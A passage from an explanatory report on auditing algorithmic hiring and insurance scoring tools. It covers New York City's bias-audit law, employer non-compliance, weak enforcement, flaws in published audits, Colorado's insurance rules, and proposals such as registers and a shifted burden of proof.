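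When a group is small, one person's result can change the ratio a lot. In the same example, 7 of 17 Native American women advance, compared with 215 of 412 white men, which gives a ratio of 0.79. If one more of those women had advanced, the ratio would have been 0.90. The auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, as these women do. This avoids misleading numbers, but it also means nobody learns how the software treats them.

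The city's example also contains a mistake. The table by race shows 408 Hispanic applicants, of whom 204 advance, for a ratio of 0.97. The table by race and sex together shows only 395, of whom 172 advance, which would make the ratio 0.84. People of unknown sex can't explain the gap, because the first table has 13 more applicants but 32 more who advance. The example is only an illustration, but it shows that a table of ratios can be wrong and that someone has to check the arithmetic.

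### How few employers posted anything

In late 2023, Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for the required documents as a job seeker would (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students searched the websites and recruitment profiles of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6 per cent), notices from 13 (3.3 per cent) and both from only 11. Many searches ended without success after 17 or more pages.

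The sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops or warehouses. The students did not submit applications, so they would have missed any notice an employer emailed to people after they applied. But even where employers had posted documents, ordinary applicants would seldom have found them.

Wright and colleagues do not accuse the other employers of breaking the law, because outsiders cannot tell whether their silence is a violation. They call this situation *null compliance*. An employer with nothing on its website may use no such software, may believe the law does not cover it, or may have hidden a bad result. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law did not apply to them.

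An employer can decide this for itself because of how the city defined a covered tool. The law applies only if the employer does one of three things:

- relies on the software's output alone
- gives that output more weight than any other single factor
- uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

Suppose two employers buy the same software for scoring CVs. One gives the score a weight of 40 per cent and an interview and a written test 30 per cent each, so it needs an audit. The other weights all three equally, so it doesn't need one. An applicant with a poor score could lose the job at either firm, but only the employer knows the weights. Nobody has to approve the employer's decision, and the law provides no formal way to challenge it.

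The definition has other gaps that would matter if lawmakers copied it for driving. It covers software only if a computer at least partly chose the inputs or their weights. It might therefore exclude a driving score like the European app's, whose weights the insurer picks, but would probably include Tesla's, whose numbers came from statistical modelling. The law also protects only people who have applied for a specific job, so it would not have helped the women who never saw the job adverts on Facebook.

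Employers also have a financial reason not to comply. After the first violation, the penalty is at most $1,500 per violation per day, which Wright and colleagues put at a maximum of $547,500 a year. A posted ratio below 0.8 could become evidence in a discrimination suit that costs far more. In a companion study, audit firms said some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

The law may still have had some effect. One employer told the researchers that, to comply, it had stopped using such software for New York jobs. That removes the risk of biased software there, but the people who replaced it may be biased too, and no law requires the employer to measure that.

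### What the city's enforcement missed

The city relied on complaints to find violations. In June 2025 Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga, who heads the department that enforces the law, told the city council that it had not received a significant number of them. She added that her department was not expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination and had received no new resources to enforce the law (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025).

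The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, found one reason for the lack of complaints. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) says the Comptroller reported in December 2025 that 75 per cent of test calls about hiring software to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department. Applicants who suspected something could therefore have complained without the department knowing.

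The Comptroller's auditors also rechecked 32 companies whose posted audits the department had reviewed. The department had found one problem, and the auditors found at least 17 potential violations. Nobody had proved these violations, but if they are real, the department missed at least 16 of them. Its staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Both reviews covered only companies that had posted something, so neither shows how many employers should have posted an audit and did not.

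The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, interviews and demonstrations of the software. It now has a more aggressive leader, Sam Levine, who ran consumer protection at the FTC under Lina Khan. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division, and that algorithmic decisions are among its priorities. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how such software affects employees. Repeating the students' search would be an easy way to see whether more employers now post audits.

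### What is in the published audits

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to November 2024 for *Auditing the Audits*. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering only about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies. At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53 per cent of the audits.

That seems to contradict Wright and colleagues, who found only nine ratios below 0.8 out of 386. (They describe this as 96 per cent above the line, but their count gives nearly 98.) Much of the difference may come from counting ratios in one case and audits in the other. A full audit can report 23 ratios, so if one ratio in 43 were low at random, about 42 per cent of full audits would contain at least one low ratio. An employer and a critic could therefore cite very different figures for the same audits, and both would be accurate.

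Missing data are a bigger problem. In 83 per cent of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could move the results. In the city's example, the software also assessed 250 people of unknown race or sex. If all of them were Black, the ratio for Black applicants would fall from 0.84 to 0.51 if none advanced and rise to 1.27 if all did. Both extremes are unlikely, but on such assumptions 70 per cent of the ratios Gerchick and colleagues examined could be below 0.8, compared with 28 per cent if the missing people had the same mix of race and sex as the rest.

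About one audit report in six used "test data" instead of real decisions, which the law allows when there are too few real applicants. In at least one case the auditor had produced applicants' scores with a random number generator, and such scores will look fair however biased the software is.

The prescribed measure can also miss important bias. For software that scores people, the auditor counts how many in each group score above the median. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is 1, which indicates no disparity. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 16 of them are men, a woman's chance of an interview is a quarter of a man's. The law does not require auditors to calculate that figure. It also does not require them to test for age bias, so an audit under this law would not have had to look for the fault in iTutorGroup's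 software, which rejected older applicants.

### What insurance regulators can see

Insurers file their pricing rules with state regulators, a form of inspection that employers do not face. A filing for a driving score might show that low scorers pay more and make more claims. It is much less likely to show how a vendor got the data or what the drivers knew. A regulator could have approved a price based on GM's data without learning how GM had enrolled its customers.

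A 2021 Colorado law forbids unfair discrimination through outside data and algorithms. The Colorado Division of Insurance issued rules for life insurers in 2023 and extended them to motor and health insurers in August 2025 with *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025). According to Actuarial Review, the regulation expressly covers telematics. It also requires insurers to set up a system for managing the risks, with their boards responsible for it. Faegre Drinker (2025) explains that motor insurers must send the regulator an interim report by December 2025, a full report by 1 July 2026 and another every year after that.

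These rules cover how an insurer manages its algorithms but don't set a standard for the results. As of September 2025, the regulator had not yet issued its guidance on numerical testing, according to Debevoise's *Colorado Approves Extension of AI Regulation to Health and Auto Insurers* (2025). An insurer could therefore have sound committees and complete paperwork and still overcharge people who work late. Insurers send their reports to the regulator, so drivers will learn what is in them only if the regulator or an insurer publishes it.

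Even so, the regulator could learn something new from the reports. Before the rules took shape, an official said in Government Technology's *Colorado Aims to Prevent AI-Driven Discrimination in Insurance* that it was unclear how extensively insurers used unconventional data. The regulator had surveyed only ten companies. Compulsory reports from every motor insurer that uses such data give a much better count, provided they all disclose that use.

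Other states have mostly followed the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, through which state regulators coordinate. In its model bulletin of December 2023, the association asks insurers to keep a written programme for governing AI, including systems bought from vendors, and warns that regulators may ask to see the documents. About half the states have adopted the bulletin. The association has also drafted an evaluation tool, which states planned to try out in 2026. It consists of questionnaires that examiners would use to ask insurers how many AI systems they have, how they govern them, which systems carry high risks and what data the systems rely on. This would give regulators something close to a private register of systems, but it would depend on insurers' own answers. Neither the bulletin nor the tool sets a fairness threshold that insurers must meet.

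An audit of insurance prices could not simply use New York's impact ratio, because insurers are allowed to charge riskier drivers more. A better measure is the *loss ratio*, the share of premiums that the insurer pays out in claims. Suppose the day worker who pays $632 and the late-shift cleaner who pays $695 each represent a large group of similar drivers. The claims figures are invented.

| | Premium | Average claims | Loss ratio |
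|---|---|---|---|
| Day workers | $632 | $440 | 70% |
| Late-shift workers, if the score is accurate | $695 | $484 | 70% |
| Late-shift workers, if the score is too harsh | $695 | $440 | 63% |

In the last row, late-shift workers get back less in claims for each dollar they pay (a lower loss ratio), so the score overcharges them. An insurer could calculate this in an afternoon. If the loss ratios were equal, we would know that the cleaner was not paying for nonexistent risks, but the charge could still be unfair.

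Insurers do not usually record their customers' race, which makes some comparisons harder. Colorado's early draft for life insurers would have had them estimate it from names and addresses. The Dutch audit tried another method on the risk scores that the country's student-finance agency used for more than 250,000 students between 2012 and 2023. Software grouped similar students into clusters and looked for clusters that fared worse than the rest. The results pointed to disparities affecting students with a non-European migration background, which were already known from other evidence. The method can also pick out clusters by chance, so people still have to judge whether a difference is unfair.

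### Can better rules fix the audits?

Critics say that auditors will be lenient with the clients who pay them. New York bars auditors who helped build the software or who have a financial stake in the employer or vendor, but the audit fee does not count as a stake. Gerchick and colleagues found one auditor that announced whether tools had "passed", even when data on most applicants' race or sex was missing. They found no case in which it had publicly failed a tool.

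Audit firms reply that audits of company accounts work the same way. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) proposes audits against fixed criteria, modelled on financial auditing, and develops criteria for the New York law. Fixed criteria would make it harder for an auditor to pick a flattering test. But accountants also face professional standards, inspectors and lawsuits, which auditors of algorithms mostly do not yet face.

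Changing who pays the auditors can also help. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in a two-year experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then cut their pollution. Bias is harder to measure than smoke, but auditors face much the same incentives in both cases.

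At least one audit firm partly agrees with critics that the law's measures are too narrow. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe the law's tests as a minimum and discuss the limits of its metrics, its demographic categories and the data that auditors receive. They work for Eticas.ai, an audit firm that sells broader tests, so they gain if the law demands more. Gerchick and colleagues, who have no such stake, make a similar complaint.

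Better audits do nothing about undeclared systems. Wright and colleagues propose applying the law to any software that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, regardless of how the employer says it uses the result. An employer that gives the score a third of the weight in its hiring decisions would then need an audit too.

### When record-keeping adds to the monitoring

Audits need records, and keeping records changes what people do. In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 practitioners about the records their organisations keep on algorithmic systems. They found conflicts between organisations' own goals and external requirements, and employees who resisted the new procedures. The survey relies on practitioners' reports, so it shows that these problems occur but does not measure how much harm they do.

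Their example is software that monitors whether staff come to the office. To defend the system to a regulator, the employer has to define good attendance, decide how often to log each person's entry card, and store the results. The accountability rules could therefore lead the employer to track staff more closely than before. The same records may also help workers by showing them which thresholds the software applies.

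Many GM owners say their driving reports included someone else's trips. A cabin camera could record who was at the wheel, but only by identifying people, which EU rules forbid distraction-warning systems to do. A less intrusive rule would require the company to mark the driver as unknown and would bar insurers from treating the trip as the owner's.

### Reaching systems that nobody has declared

Four proposals would give outsiders more to work with.

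Stewart's *evidentiary rights*, such as the right to rerun a decision with changed inputs, would let people get evidence before suing. In high-risk fields, a licensed representative would run the tests. Earlier access to evidence might shorten disputes. In Stewart's survey, 17 of the 28 cases in which people had no evidence were still unresolved, compared with 31 of the 140 in which they had some. But evidence helps only if the law forbids what it reveals. People lost all six cases against online platforms in which they had full evidence, because American law shields platforms from liability. Likewise, a cleaner might prove that her hours raised her premium, but her state might allow that.

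A *register* is a public list of systems, their purposes and their sources of data. Wright and colleagues and Gerchick and colleagues both want a central collection of New York's audits. Gerchick and colleagues also want old versions kept, because some employers replaced each audit with the next. Registers could also help people who challenge AI follow Pi and colleagues' advice to map the supply chain early. But registers help only the people who check them. The GasBuddy users who say they had never heard of Arity also say that one Arity company is on California's register of data brokers.

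Protected access would let approved researchers obtain companies' data and test their systems without being punished for it. In 2021 Facebook shut down the accounts of New York University researchers who were collecting its political adverts through volunteers' browsers. The EU's Digital Services Act now lets approved researchers request data from the largest online platforms, which must also pay for yearly independent audits. The Act does not cover carmakers or insurers. Extending such access to them would need strict limits, because records of where people drive are still sensitive when researchers hold them.

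The last proposal is to *shift the burden of proof*. Under Cofone and Strandburg's scheme, a company would first disclose figures that reveal little, such as its error rates and its results for different groups. If the errors fell mostly on one group, or mostly favoured the company, the law would presume that the company owed further disclosure unless it could justify the pattern. The pattern alone would not prove discrimination. An insurer with loss ratios of 70 per cent for day workers and 63 per cent for late-shift workers would have to explain the gap. A city could counter null compliance the same way, by presuming that any employer with scoring software is covered until the employer shows otherwise.

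| Proposal | Can it reveal a hidden system? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Evidentiary rights | No, the person must already know of the decision | Shows one person's result, not a pattern |
| Register | Yes, if companies declare honestly | Few people read it, and omissions are easy |
| Researcher access | Sometimes, by pooling many people's files | Needs a law, funding and safeguards for privacy |
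| Shifted burden of proof | Only if it covers whether a system exists | Someone must first identify the company |

For hidden driving scores, a register with penalties for omissions would be the most useful first step, because the other three measures work much better once someone knows which companies are involved. A shifted burden of proof would then discourage companies from withholding the results. Evidentiary rights would help people such as Rosa, whose report included her son's trips, once an insurer had told them about the score.

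### What would show that an audit regime works

The number of audits is a poor measure of how well they work, since a tool that gives random scores can pass one. Coverage, the share of systems in use that are declared or audited, is a better measure, and regulators can check it by comparing sellers' records with buyers' declarations. LexisNexis knows which insurers buy its driving reports, and insurers tell regulators which data they use. If LexisNexis billed 40 insurers for the reports and only 12 had declared them, the register would cover 30 per cent of those insurers. New York could likewise compare software vendors' customer lists with the list of employers that post audits.

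Auditors' ability to find faults also needs a direct test. A regulator could plant a known fault in a scoring system, such as a 10 per cent surcharge on one group, and count how many auditors found it. It could also have a second team repeat a random sample of audits, as the Comptroller did in New York. If the two teams agreed on 16 problems out of 17, that would be good evidence that the first team was competent, whereas agreement on at most one, as in New York, is good evidence that it was not.

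An effective audit regime should at first reveal more bad results, because companies would have to publish the ones they had hidden. The gaps between groups should then shrink in new data that the companies did not select. In insurance, the loss ratios of day and late-shift workers would move closer together, and insurers would send refunds to people who had never complained.
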